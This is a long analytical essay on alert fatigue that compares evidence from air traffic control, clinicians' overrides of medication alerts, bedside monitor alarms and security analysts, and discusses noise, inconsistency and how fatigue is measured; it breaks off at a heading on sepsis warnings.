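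The UCLA and New York results are compatible if clinicians stop paying attention to reminders in general, whether they have grown used to them or learned that most are not worth reading. Ancker and colleagues found that clinicians mostly did not tire of one particular reminder after its launch. Murad and colleagues counted all the reminders a doctor had seen and found that responses fell as that total grew.

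The timing and relevance of alerts matter as well as their number. One doctor whom Newton and colleagues interviewed described opening a patient's record with a specific goal and dismissing an alert about something else. Another said that the hospital's alerts were so ineffective that doctors didn't rely on them, "so there's no fatigue involved there". That doctor distrusted the alerts without feeling overwhelmed by them.

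### Why air traffic controllers kept responding

The main evidence against a general cry-wolf effect comes from air traffic control. Radar software gives a conflict alert when it predicts that two aircraft will soon come closer than the rules allow. In *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined the radar tracks around 497 of these alerts at five US facilities. For each alert, they determined whether it was true, whether an aircraft then changed course, how long the controller took to respond, and whether the aircraft came too close.

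Overall, 47 percent of the alerts were false, and the rate differed between facilities. Controllers at the facilities with the most false alerts did not ignore more true alerts or respond later, as would be expected if false alerts had undermined their trust. Their aircraft also did not lose the required separation more often. Wickens and colleagues concluded that there appeared to be no cry-wolf effect.

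They also found that controllers often acted before the alert. In an earlier report for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control*, Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai (2007) studied 607 conflict alerts using radar data and voice recordings. When controllers responded to a conflict, they did so before the alert 67 percent of the time. At the centres that handle aircraft between airports, controllers did not respond to 62 percent of the alerts, but none of those cases led to an operational error, the FAA's term for a breach of the separation rules.

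Many alerts concerned conflicts that controllers had already resolved, or situations that resolved themselves within seconds. Allendoerfer and colleagues estimated that 81 to 87 percent of conflict alerts were a nuisance in this sense. Their figure is much higher than 47 percent because it includes alerts that were correct under the software's rules but gave the controller no useful information. Someone who saw only the log of unanswered alerts might have mistakenly diagnosed severe alert fatigue.

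Several differences between controllers and laboratory subjects could explain the result. Watching the radar is the controllers' main job, so the alert supports a task they are already doing. They can check it at a glance, and being able to do so greatly reduced how often people ignored alarms in the experiments by Manzey and colleagues. FAA procedures require controllers to "evaluate the reason for the alert without delay". 53 percent of their alerts were true, a share at which the people in Getty's experiment still responded quickly.

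Expertise and high stakes alone are less convincing explanations, because Cafarelli's fighter pilots were also experts and faced a simulated threat to their lives. The more important difference is probably that controllers could see the aircraft on their screens, while pilots had fewer ways to find a missile without the sensor. If so, the result should apply to people who watch the situation anyway, but not to those who look only when alerted, such as a nurse with patients in several rooms.

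The study is also limited evidence about controllers. It compared only five facilities, a small number for detecting a relationship with the false alert rate. And if controllers usually act before the alert, their response times are weak evidence of how they respond in the rare conflict they have overlooked, when only the alert can help.

The FAA commissioned the 2007 report after several incidents in which controllers seemed not to have responded properly to alerts. In it, Allendoerfer and colleagues warned that so many nuisance alerts might desensitise controllers. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024) raises a similar concern that controllers might come to disregard all warnings in systems where frequent false conflict alerts sound the same as other warnings. Both concerns are consistent with the 2009 finding, which covers ordinary operations at facilities where about half the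 alerts were true.

### Can it be rational to ignore alerts?

Ignoring alarms was often rational in the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues. Students couldn't check the alarms, and they lost the same number of points for missing a real problem as for responding to a false alarm. When fewer than half of the alarms were true, ignoring all of them gave the most correct decisions. It also left more time for the other task, filling supply orders, and students whose alarms were at most 50 percent true filled more orders than the rest. Manzey and colleagues add that ignoring alarms is not rational from the point of view of safety, because a miss can do far more harm than a false alarm.

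The option to check changes the calculation. A person can then ignore the alarm, act on it at once, or check it first. If p is again the share of alarms that are true, and a check always reveals the truth, the expected costs are:

- ignoring: p × the harm of missing a real problem;
- acting at once: (1 − p) × the cost of needless action;
- checking: the cost of the check.

The best response to an alarm is the one that loses the fewest points. Manzey and colleagues say that students in the second experiment "over-checked" the least accurate alarms, but judging by the points, they seem to have lost little by it. When 10 percent of alarms were true, about four in every 100 containers set off a true alarm, so checking instead of ignoring gained about 16 points. Students in the three groups with the least accurate alarms filled about 14 fewer orders on average than students who couldn't check,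 which lost them about 21 points. Checking therefore lost slightly more points than it gained when 10 percent of alarms were true. At 30 percent, it gained nearly 60 points, which was well worth the time.

The same reasoning explains why a busy person might rationally ignore an alarm that a less busy one should answer. Suppose 2 percent of a monitor's alarms are true and a missed emergency does 100 times as much harm as a nurse's wasted trip to the bedside. Ignoring an alarm then does as much harm, on average, as two wasted trips, so the nurse should go. But if going means leaving another patient who needs help, the trip may do three times as much harm as usual, and the overloaded nurse would be making a reasonable decision to stay.

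This defence doesn't justify answering an arbitrary half of identical alarms, as many students did. It also depends on p being right for the alarm in question. If 2 percent of all alarms on a ward are true, the share will be higher for a patient who is getting worse, and a nurse who uses the ward's average for that patient will underestimate the danger. A person who dismisses alarms out of habit doesn't estimate p at all, even if dismissing them usually turns out to be right.

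## How does ignoring some alerts make decisions inconsistent?

People make inconsistent decisions when they answer some alerts and ignore others for reasons unrelated to the cases. Those who answer every alert, or none, treat similar cases the same way.

### Why answering half is the least consistent

Suppose a nurse answers each alert with probability p, whoever the patient is and whatever the nurse did last time. (Here p is the chance that the nurse answers, not the share of alerts that are true.) Two patients in the same condition set off one alert each. The nurse treats them differently by answering only the first alert or only the second. Each of these has a probability of p × (1 − p), so:

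chance of different treatment = 2p(1 − p)

| Share of alerts answered | Both patients get a response | Only one does | Neither does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 18% | 81% |
| 50% | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| 90% | 81% | 18% | 1% |

When two patients trigger the same alert, a nurse who answers a random 10 percent of alerts is exactly as likely to respond the same way to both as a nurse who answers a random 90 percent. But the nurse who answers 10 percent usually leaves both patients without help.

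Real response rates are often near 50 percent. In *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, intensive care nurses responded effectively to 38.9 percent of alarms before an intervention to improve alarm management and 46.9 percent afterwards. A response was effective if the nurse checked the alarm and then dealt with its cause or told a doctor. If the nurses had chosen which alarms to respond to at random, the chance of treating two identical alarms differently would have risen slightly, from 47.5 to 49.8 percent, even though more patients got help.

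Better alerts can make decisions less consistent. *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts* reports that doctors accepted 56.55 percent of alerts from MedGuard, a machine-learning system that looks for missing diagnoses and unsuitable prescriptions. For older rule-based systems, it cites override rates as high as 96.2 percent. If doctors chose at random which alerts to accept, two identical cases would get different treatment 7 percent of the time at the 96.2 percent override rate and 49 percent of the time at MedGuard's rate.

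Doctors don't choose at random, so the true figures are probably lower. Whether answering only some alerts is inconsistent depends on how people choose which ones to answer. For example, nurses on a ward might answer an oxygen alarm only if it lasts more than 15 seconds. If half of the alarms last that long, the nurses answer half, but they always respond to identical alarms in the same way.

### Two officers with different habits

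Suppose two officers share a stream of alerts about people under supervision. One answers 90 percent of alerts and the other 30 percent, each choosing at random, and each gets half of the cases. Together they answer 60 percent. The variance of a yes-or-no decision is the share of yes answers times the share of no answers, and here it splits into two parts:

- total variance: 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24;
- between the officers: the average of (0.9 − 0.6)² and (0.3 − 0.6)² = 0.09;
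- within each officer's own decisions: the average of 0.9 × 0.1 and 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.15.

If cases are assigned to officers at random, two identical cases get different treatment 48 percent of the time, which is twice the total variance. The figure is 66 percent if the cases go to different officers and averages 30 percent if the same officer handles both.

A manager who compared the officers' response rates would notice only the difference between them, which is the smaller part of the inconsistency. If both officers answered 60 percent of alerts, that difference would disappear, but two identical cases would still get different treatment 48 percent of the time, because each officer would still be choosing at random. If both answered 90 percent, identical cases would get different treatment only 18 percent of the time.

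### Level, pattern and occasion noise

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein popularised a similar division in their book *Noise* (2021). Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes (2024), in *Precision in the Face of Noise*, summarise it for doctors who plan radiation treatment. Level noise is a steady difference between people, such as one doctor always drawing larger treatment areas than another. Pattern noise is inconsistency in how people handle particular cases. Occasion noise is the part of pattern noise that comes from passing conditions, such as fatigue or time pressure. The book relates them by two formulas:

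- system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²
- total error = bias² + system noise²

In the two-officer example, the 0.09 is level noise and the 0.15 is pattern noise. All of the pattern noise is occasion noise because the officers choose at random, but real officers may have fixed preferences. If one answers only curfew alerts and the other only alerts about a damaged tag, they can have equal response rates and never contradict themselves, yet disagree on every case. An auditor would have to show the same officer the same case twice to distinguish a fixed preference from a passing mood.

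The second formula applies to someone who ignores nearly every alert. If every alert warrants action and the person answers 10 percent of them, squared bias is 0.81 and squared noise is 0.09. If the person answers 50 percent, both are 0.25. Squared noise nearly triples, but total error, the sum of the two, falls from 0.90 to 0.50.

*Shutting Out Noise and Understanding Artificial Intelligence*, an article in the Michigan Law Review, notes complaints that the book gets some statistics wrong, leaves discussions half-finished and omits earlier scholarship. Splitting variance in this way is standard statistics, so the officer example doesn't depend on the book. But the complaints are a reason to be more cautious about estimates of how much noise there is, such as Sibony's remark to McKinsey Quarterly that about three-quarters of a performance rating is noise. The error formula is also limited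 when applied to alerts, because it counts ignoring a true alert as no worse than answering a false one.

### How much people differ on the same alerts

The most direct evidence comes from *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (Ghifiardi and Rachman, 2026), in which three security analysts at an Indonesian telecommunications company reviewed the same 2,000 past alerts without seeing the earlier verdicts or any computer scores. One analyst escalated 62.2 percent of the alerts, another 24.2 percent and the third 17.2 percent. Their agreement was no better than chance, with an average Cohen's kappa of −0.021 (1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance).

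By the same calculation as for the two officers, the gap in escalation rates explains only about 17 percent of the variance in decisions to escalate. The analysts differed mainly in which alerts they escalated. According to the earlier verdicts, about half of the alerts were real threats. The analyst who escalated the most alerts caught nearly all of these threats. The one who escalated 24.2 percent of all alerts caught 25.1 percent of the threats, about what random choice would give. The third caught only 4.8 percent, far fewer than by random choice, and so was probably following a different rule.

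Three analysts are too few to show how much analysts usually disagree. The task was also unlike normal work. Each session lasted about 45 minutes, or less than 1.5 seconds per alert, so the analysts must have judged many alerts in bulk or barely looked at them.

Agreement was higher, with a kappa of 0.588, when two analysts reviewed alerts selected by an anomaly detector. Ghifiardi and Rachman take this as a sign that well-ranked queues make analysts more consistent. But these alerts came from only 55 groups of similar alerts, and one analyst had not reviewed the original 2,000. Even with this higher agreement, both analysts missed most of the recorded threats. One escalated 6.1 percent of the alerts and missed 84 percent of the threats, while the other escalated 14.3 percent and missed 65 percent.

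Differences between people can matter much more in the laboratory. Individual students in Schuler and Yang's study became more predictable over time, with most coming to act without checking either nearly every time an alarm sounded or almost never. The standard deviation of the students' rates of acting without checking rose from 0.36 to 0.46. By the end, differences between students accounted for roughly 85 percent of the variance, though each student's rate came from only seven or eight alarms. Yet their average score for finding threats hardly changed, so different ways of responding don't always lead to different results.

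Clinic records are less direct evidence of inconsistency, because clinicians see different patients. Ancker and colleagues studied primary care clinicians and found that the middle half accepted between 11.8 and 28.5 percent of their reminders. Physicians and nurse practitioners both rarely accepted drug alerts, but nurse practitioners were more than four times as likely to do so, after adjusting for differences such as how ill their patients were.

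Software can also sort alerts inconsistently. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) compared five ways of using language models to sort security alerts. Of 225 alerts about real attacks, all five methods caught 32 and all five missed 26. For the other 167, or 74 percent, the result depended on the method. Only three of the 225 looked identical to harmless activity, so ambiguous alerts explain little of this variation. A centre that used only one method would avoid these disagreements, but it would have no other method to catch the attacks that one missed.

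### Timing, queues and what came before

*Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time* (Bonafide, Lin and colleagues, 2015) used 210 hours of video of 36 nurses at a children's hospital. It reports how long a nurse took to enter the room, or look in through a window or door, after a potentially critical alarm sounded with no clinician present. The median was 3.3 minutes in intensive care and 9.8 minutes on an ordinary ward, where the middle half of responses took between 3.2 and 22.4 minutes.

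Nurses took longer to respond to a patient's alarm when that patient had set off more alarms that needed no action in the previous two hours. The analysis accounted for differences between nurses, so the result can't be explained just by slower nurses having patients with more alarms. But Bonafide and colleagues had too few nurses and patients to adjust for workload or for how ill each child was. They also filmed only on weekdays between 9 am and 6 pm, so the results may not hold at night.

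The same team later filmed 38 nurses for more than 500 hours. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Alarm fatigue*, nurses responded fastest early in a shift, when they had less than a year's experience, when they had only one patient, after an earlier alarm that had needed action, and when the alarm was for a lethal heart rhythm. A lethal rhythm is a good reason to respond quickly, and an earlier emergency may be too, but the hour of the shift and the nurse's experience are unrelated to how much danger the patient is in.

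Tiredness has also been linked to worse decisions in work without alerts. TechTarget describes a study in which a machine-learning model learned to recognise notes by emergency doctors who had worked at least four of the previous days. Signs of fatigue in the notes were associated with worse decisions. This makes it more plausible that tiredness affects how people respond to alerts, but the study did not test that.

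Ancker and colleagues found that acceptance was lower when there were more reminders per visit. This is the nearest evidence on whether the length of the queue affects a clinician's decisions. A direct test would give the same clinician the same reminder in a short queue and in a long one.

### Unequal treatment and unreliable records

In the example, an alert has a 90 percent chance of getting a response from one officer and a 30 percent chance from the other. This difference favours no group if people are assigned to officers at random, but if each officer covers one district, everyone in one district gets closer attention. That attention helps a patient, but it may lead to a sanction for a person under supervision.

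Repeated alerts can reduce the inequality. If a condition persists and triggers ten separate alerts, an officer who answers 30 percent at random has a 97 percent chance of answering at least one. Repetition helps less in an emergency, where the first response may come too late, or with an officer who always ignores that kind of alert.

Ignoring some alerts also distorts the record of which alerts were true. Suppose 20 percent of alerts are true in both districts, but an alert is recorded as true only if an officer confirms it. Officers will record 18 percent of all alerts as true in one district and 6 percent in the other, so people in the first will seem to break the rules three times as often. Dividing confirmed alerts by answered alerts gives the correct 20 percent for both, but only because these officers choose at random which alerts to answer. If they instead answer the alerts that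 look most serious, the answered alerts are not a representative sample.

A system trained on such records can make the problem worse. If it counts unanswered alerts as false, it will estimate that 6 percent of alerts in the second district are true, and it may move that district's alerts down the queue. If that halves the officer's response rate, the next record will show 3 percent, although nothing about the people under supervision has changed.

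Ghifiardi and Rachman warn that analysts' old habits could also survive in their own data, through the category that the company's software gave each alert. These categories matched the analysts' past verdicts almost perfectly, scoring 0.995 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. The step that turned categories into numbers for the study's models did not learn from verdicts, but engineers may have revised the rules behind the categories over the years in response to what analysts escalated. Ghifiardi and Rachman recommend checking whether the categories vary with the analyst, the shift or the age of the rule before anyone relies on the models.

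*Machine Learning Approach to Reduce Alert Fatigue* describes a model trained to predict whether each physician would accept or reject an alert. The plan was to use its predictions to make some alerts less intrusive. This could spare physicians many useless interruptions, but if a physician has been wrongly dismissing an important kind of alert, the system would make that alert easier to overlook. Two physicians with identical patients could then see different warnings. The analysis left out the reasons physicians typed when they overrode an alert. Those reasons might have helped separate sound dismissals from hasty ones.

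### Discretion or inconsistency?

Some variation is legitimate, because people often know about things that the system doesn't register, such as a patient's loose electrode. Wahid and colleagues warn that strictly following guidelines and checklists can constrain a doctor's judgment in unusual cases.

Even the delays that Bonafide and colleagues measured may be partly reasonable, because a child whose monitor has given 80 useless alarms in two hours is probably more likely than other children to set off another. In *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System*, emergency doctors overrode 57.1 percent of alerts for the most severely ill patients and 63.5 percent for the least ill, so they seem to have considered how ill the patient was. But residents overrode more alerts than senior doctors did. This suggests that the decision also depended on the doctor, though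 residents may have seen different kinds of patients.

A noise audit, as Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein call it, is one way to test whether people decide differently because some of them have extra information about a case. Several people judge the same cases independently. They need everything they would normally know, because removing this context may create disagreements that would not occur at work. If they still disagree, extra information about the case can't be the reason.

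A hospital or security centre can also investigate a random sample of the alerts that people ignored, to estimate how many were true. Suppose 20 of 100 alerts are true and staff answer 50. If they choose at random, they will answer about ten of the true ones. If they answer 18 of them, they are using information that the system lacks or fails to use. Staff could choose well overall and still treat some identical cases differently. An auditor could look for this by checking whether the shift, the member of staff or the preceding alerts predict the response. Assigning cases to staff at random would rule out differences between the cases as the explanation.

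*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review of 23 studies, found that expert reviewers agreed closely on whether overrides were appropriate, with kappas of 0.79 to 0.97. But reviewers can judge only what is in the record. If a nurse ignored an alarm because she had just left the patient's bedside, but didn't write that down, a reviewer may count her sound decision as an error.

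## How often do clinicians override alerts, and how often are they wrong to?

In most studies, clinicians override more than half of the medication alerts they receive, and in some they override nearly all. Many of these overrides are appropriate. The share that is wrong depends on the type of alert and the standard reviewers apply, and nobody can work it out from the override rate alone.

### What the prescriber sees

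Suppose a patient takes citalopram for depression, and a hospital doctor orders ondansetron for nausea. Both drugs can lengthen the QT interval, the time the heart's lower chambers take to contract and recover in each beat. If the interval gets too long, a dangerous rhythm can follow. When the doctor enters the order, the software finds the pair in a database of known interactions and shows a warning. The doctor can cancel the order or override the warning.

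Some systems prompt clinicians for a reason when they override an alert. At the large American teaching hospital described in *Determining Inappropriate Medication Alerts from "Inaccurate Warning" Overrides* (2018), doctors could override without explanation or pick from up to six reasons, including "Benefit outweighs risk", "Patient tolerated before" and "Will monitor". If they picked one, they couldn't add a comment. *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records* (2020) found 177 different reasons across ten American sites, with between 3 and 100 at each site. Many of them had nothing to do with drug interactions.

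"Will monitor" is one of the most common reasons doctors choose when they override an alert. It records a plan, but the log doesn't show whether anyone carried it out. A doctor who considered the risk and ordered an ECG leaves the same entry as one who clicked the first item on the list.

### How often clinicians override

Two recent meta-analyses estimate different average override rates for drug-interaction alerts. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) pooled 16 articles and estimated that doctors override 90 percent of these alerts (95 percent confidence interval, 85 to 95 percent). *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, estimated 79.8 percent (73.0 to 86.7 percent). It includes 44 studies,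 25 of which reported how often clinicians accepted or overrode alerts.

Neither average is a good guide to a particular hospital. In the preprint, rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4 to 95.7 percent. In the 2024 analysis, I², the share of the variation between studies that isn't due to chance, was 100 percent. The hospitals had different software, patients and rules about when to show a warning.

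The type of alert matters too. The review of 23 studies in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* gives these ranges:

| What the alert is about | Share overridden | Share of overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46–95% | 63.4–100% |
| Drug interaction | 56.3–95.6% | 0–95% |
| Dose | 82–96.8% | 43.9–88.8% |
| Risk to older patients | 2.1–87.1% | 14.3–57% |
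| Kidney function | 74.4–97.1% | 27–87.5% |

Override rates can differ by setting even for the same type of alert. One study in the review found that doctors overrode 94 percent of interaction alerts in the emergency department and 57 percent on general wards. Another hospital study, *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients* (Nanji, Seger and colleagues, 2017), found that clinicians overrode 73.3 percent of alerts about allergies, interactions and duplicate drugs.

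Doctors don't reliably accept more alerts when the label is more serious. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports that prescribers at a large teaching hospital overrode 88.2 percent of 38,409 alerts about "very severe" interactions between 2019 and 2021. But 49.8 percent of the alerts came from a single combination of two kinds of blood thinner, so the high override rate may reflect one rule in the software as much as the doctors' behavior.

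Override rates can also rise over time. Pharmaceutical Press' *What is alert fatigue in healthcare?* (2026), an article from a company that sells drug reference software, describes a study of more than 611,000 allergy alerts at two American hospitals, where the override rate rose to about 88 percent over ten years. The rise is consistent with alert fatigue, but the doctors' main reason for overriding was that the alert was irrelevant, for example because the patient had taken the drug before without trouble. Wrong entries in allergy lists tend to stay there and trigger the same alert again. In the "Inaccurate warning" study, doctors corrected the patient's allergy list after only one of 48 allergy overrides. More worryingly, doctors in the ten-year study overrode up to 74 percent of alerts about serious reactions with a strong clinical basis.

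Researchers count overrides in different ways. Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, studied an emergency department in Seoul where the software shows a warning beside the order and requires no response. The team's earlier study used the computer log, which recorded an override only if the doctor left the order unchanged, and found a rate of 61.9 percent. When they read the patients' records, they found that many doctors had removed the order after the alert and then prescribed the same thing again. Counting any identical order within 48 hours as an override gave a rate of 92.9 percent. The two studies used different samples and drug databases, so the new definition doesn't explain the whole difference. But of 182 alerts logged as accepted, doctors had overridden at least 155.

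### Why a lower override rate can be worse

Suppose two clinics each receive 1,000 alerts. Doctors in clinic A override 900 of them, 50 wrongly. Doctors in clinic B override 600, 200 wrongly. Clinic B leaves more patients at risk, because its doctors override four times as many alerts that warranted action. A manager who compared only override rates would still prefer clinic B.

| | Clinic A | Clinic B |
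|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Overridden | 900 | 600 |
| Wrongly overridden | 50 | 200 |
| Share of overrides that were wrong | 5.6% | 33.3% |
| Alerts that warranted action, if all accepted alerts did | 150 | 600 |
| Share of those that doctors ignored | 33.3% | 33.3% |

If every alert that doctors accepted warranted action, the last two rows show that doctors in both clinics ignored one in three of the alerts they should have acted on. Clinic A had 150 such alerts, of which its doctors accepted 100 and wrongly overrode 50, and the same calculation gives 600 for clinic B. Clinic B has the bigger safety problem, but its doctors may be no more fatigued than clinic A's. Its patients may be sicker, or its software may be better at finding real problems.

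The result changes again if some of the accepted alerts did not warrant action. Suppose that was true of 200 of the 400 alerts that clinic B's doctors accepted. Then only 400 alerts warranted action, and the doctors overrode half of them. Most studies review only the overridden alerts, so they can't show how many of the accepted ones warranted action.

Published figures also show that a hospital with a higher override rate can have fewer wrong overrides. *Determining Inappropriate Medication Alerts* cites a study in which clinicians overrode 53 percent of alerts and reviewers judged 53 percent of the overrides appropriate, leaving about 250 wrong overrides per 1,000 alerts. In another study, from the review of 23, clinicians overrode 96.2 percent of alerts, but reviewers judged 84.5 percent of the overrides appropriate, leaving about 150 wrong ones per 1,000 alerts. The hospitals used different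 alerts and reviewers, so this doesn't prove that the second was safer, but it would still have been a mistake to rank them by override rate.

### When reviewers judge the overrides

Park and colleagues judged both the alerts and the doctors' responses to them, which most studies don't do. Between August 2019 and June 2020, the emergency department's doctors placed 374,133 medication orders, and about one in ten set off an alert. A physician, a pharmacist and a nurse set criteria for each kind of alert, then reviewed a sample of 382 alerts against the patients' records. They judged only 28 of these, or 7.3 percent, clinically appropriate.

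| | Response appropriate | Response inappropriate | Reviewers couldn't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert appropriate (28) | 13 | 15 | 0 |
| Alert inappropriate (354) | 340 | 8 | 6 |

The doctors responded appropriately to 353 of the 382 alerts, or 92.4 percent. A doctor who ignored every alert would have scored slightly higher, at 92.7 percent, because 354 of the alerts were inappropriate. Doctors wrongly ignored 15 of the 28 alerts that deserved attention (first row), and this is the figure that matters for safety.

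The 7.3 percent figure can't represent all medication alerts, because Park and colleagues drew their sample from 20 alerts that doctors frequently overrode, expecting these to be less relevant. They also left out drug interactions and doses that were hard to judge, and 28 alerts is a small number. Before discussing a case, the reviewers often disagreed, with a kappa of 0.47 on whether the alert was relevant and only 0.28 on whether the response was appropriate. Reviewers agreed far more closely in the review of 23 studies. One possible reason is that doctors using the Seoul software aren't asked why they override an alert, so the reviewers had to infer it.

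A doctor's stated reason for overriding an alert can also be misleading. In the "Inaccurate warning" study, reviewers looked at cases in which intensive care doctors had given that reason. Only 22 of 493 clinicians used it, for 268 of 26,501 overrides. Reviewers examined the 93 that concerned doses, allergies or interactions and agreed with the override in 61. The doctors were usually right about allergies (40 of 48) and doses (21 of 30). Some of the false allergy alerts resulted from crude matching. For example, one patient had reacted badly to seafood, someone had recorded this as an iodine allergy, and the software then warned against the heart drug amiodarone.

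For drug interactions, reviewers judged all 15 overrides inappropriate. But their criteria counted an override as inappropriate if the interaction put the patient at any risk of harm, "despite how rare the condition may be". Intensive care staff watch patients closely and may reasonably accept a small risk. The 0 percent in the table of ranges above also seems to come from only these 15 overrides, which all had the same unusual stated reason.

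Pharmacists at the teaching hospital with the "very severe" interaction alerts were much more lenient. They recommended a change in only 3.2 percent of the overrides they reviewed, and prescribers accepted 79.2 percent of those recommendations. O'Sullivan and colleagues report that the share of overrides judged inappropriate ranged from 3.2 percent to over 90 percent across hospitals. Differences in doctors' attention can't plausibly explain all of that variation. Reviewers also use different standards, with some judging whether the alert was accurate and others whether they would have changed the prescription.

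### Do wrong overrides hurt patients?

Five of the 23 studies in the review looked for drug-related harm, and all five found more harm after inappropriate overrides. One covered six intensive care units in Boston, where possible or definite harm followed 16.5 of every 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.74 of every 100 appropriate ones. In nearly all of these cases, the drug was only a possible cause. Reviewers also tend to call an override inappropriate because the patient was at higher risk, so more harm is likely in that group anyway. The comparison suggests that reviewers can identify dangerous overrides, but it doesn't measure how much harm doctors would have prevented by following the alerts.

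Trials that compare prescribing with and without alerts come closer to answering that, but their results are disappointing. In *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, Holbrook, Silva and colleagues (2025) found only eight studies of good enough design, seven of them randomised, with 43,413 patients. Interaction alerts changed prescribing modestly (odds ratio 2.08, 95 percent confidence interval 1.01 to 4.27). They did not significantly reduce the harmful interactions they were meant to prevent (odds ratio 0.86, interval 0.56 to 1.34), though the interval is compatible with anything from a large benefit to a moderate harm. Death rates were 0.14 percent with alerts and 0.07 percent without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

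The lack of benefit could be due to ignored alerts or to the rarity of the harms. Pharmaceutical Press describes an analysis of 279,476 prescriptions that set off an alert, in which the alerts probably prevented 402 adverse drug events, or about one for every 700 of these prescriptions. If most alerts concern harms this rare, a trial would need a great many patients to detect a benefit, even if doctors responded perfectly.

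### Nobody agrees how to measure fatigue

Hospitals often treat a high override rate as a sign of alert fatigue, and a fall in the rate as a sign that the problem is solved. In *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) investigated how researchers measure alert fatigue. They searched for systematic reviews of electronic alerts for physicians, assuming that reviews would contain standard definitions, and included 22.

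Only one of the 22 reviews, by Kane-Gill and colleagues (2017), gave explicit criteria for deciding whether alert fatigue is present. It used the number of alerts, which is a supposed cause of fatigue. By that measure, a doctor who carefully answers 50 alerts a day would count as more fatigued than one who ignores ten. The reviews most often reported the number of alerts (12 reviews), the override rate (10) and the acceptance rate (10). Three reported how often overrides were appropriate or inappropriate.

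Ray and colleagues argue that this gap can lead hospitals to choose the wrong remedy. In one study they cite, drug-interaction alerts had the highest share of inappropriate overrides but not the highest override rate. If doctors overrode alerts only because of fatigue, Ray and colleagues would expect similar override rates for every type. Doctors in that study may instead have underestimated the danger of drug interactions in particular. Making the alerts more selective might then do little good and could remove some that matter, while stating the danger more clearly might help.

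Comparing override rates across alert types gives a useful clue to fatigue, but not a reliable test. Doctors could override all types equally because every type is equally poor, and fatigued doctors might still pause at a rare or unusual-looking alert. In the Boston intensive care units, doctors overrode 97.1 percent of kidney alerts and 2.3 percent of alerts about risks to older patients. They evidently did not dismiss every alert on sight, but these rates don't show whether they still read the kidney alerts.

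Ray and colleagues propose to define alert fatigue as a statistically significant and sustained fall in the rate of appropriate responses. A hospital would:

1. decide, by explicit criteria, what an appropriate response to each alert would have been;
2. establish a baseline rate of appropriate responses;
3. follow the rate over time, adjusting for other influences, such as seasonal changes in workload;
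4. count a lasting fall as fatigue, and the size of the fall as its extent.

The proposal has a clear advantage over the override rate. When the software gives more useless alerts and doctors dismiss them, the override rate rises but the appropriate response rate does not fall. Ray and colleagues say their propositions are "hypothetical and require future empirical testing". They suggest checking whether falls in the appropriate response rate coincide with more alerts, less relevant alerts, overload, distrust or desensitisation.

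The two clinics show a weakness in the appropriate response rate. Clinic A's doctors responded appropriately to 950 of 1,000 alerts and clinic B's to 800, although both ignored a third of the alerts that warranted action. If clinic A's doctors began to ignore all 150 of those alerts, their appropriate response rate would fall only from 95 to 85 percent, because they would still be right to dismiss the other 850. A hospital would see the decline far more clearly if it calculated the rate for warranted alerts alone, which would drop from 67 percent to zero.

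Another difficulty is that staff who have received thousands of reminders a year, like the New York clinicians whom Ancker and colleagues studied, may already be fatigued when the baseline is measured. Their rate could then stay low and flat, and by this definition they would have no alert fatigue. The definition therefore works best for a new alert system or new staff. Murad and colleagues followed responses to one alert for long enough to show a decline, but they measured whether doctors responded, not whether each response was appropriate.

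Newton and colleagues recommend combining clinicians' self-reports with objective measures. Interviews can reveal things that a log misses, such as whether doctors still value the system. *Understanding "Alert Fatigue" in Primary Care* (Gani, Litchfield and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nine studies of general practitioners, who complained of too many reminders and of interruptions that could endanger patients. They also welcomed the reassurance that they had not missed anything, particularly when they were busy. But self-reports can't replace a review of how doctors responded to alerts, because a doctor who clicks through alerts by habit may not know which ones mattered.

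### Alarms at the bedside

Clinicians' responses are harder to measure for heart monitor alarms than for prescribing alerts. A prescribing alert stays on the screen until the doctor responds, or is at least logged with the finished order. A monitor alarm may stop by itself, and a nurse may assess it from across the room without touching anything. Researchers therefore tend to count alarms and check whether they were true, and they know much less about whether nurses responded appropriately.

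*Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew and colleagues, 2014) followed 461 patients in five intensive care units for 31 days. The monitors produced more than 2.5 million alarms, most of them silent messages on a screen. Audible alarms averaged 187 per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes. Of the arrhythmia alarms that researchers checked one by one, 88.8 percent were false, but this is not the false alarm rate for all audible alarms.

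Official reports link alarms to deaths, but they don't show how many were due to alarm fatigue. In its 2013 warning to hospitals, the Joint Commission listed 98 alarm-related events reported between January 2009 and June 2012, 80 of which ended in death. Staff had wrongly turned alarms off in 36 of the events, and in 30 the alarm system was absent or inadequate. The same warning cited 566 alarm-related deaths reported to the US Food and Drug Administration between January 2005 and June 2010.

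Hospitals report most such events to the Joint Commission voluntarily, so the true number is probably higher. But "alarm-related" events also include those caused by broken equipment, badly chosen limits and alarms that nobody could hear, not just alert fatigue. If an alarm was switched off, staff may have silenced it after a hundred false ones, as in the case of the man with chest pain, or they may have forgotten to turn it back on after moving the patient.

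### Sepsis warnings

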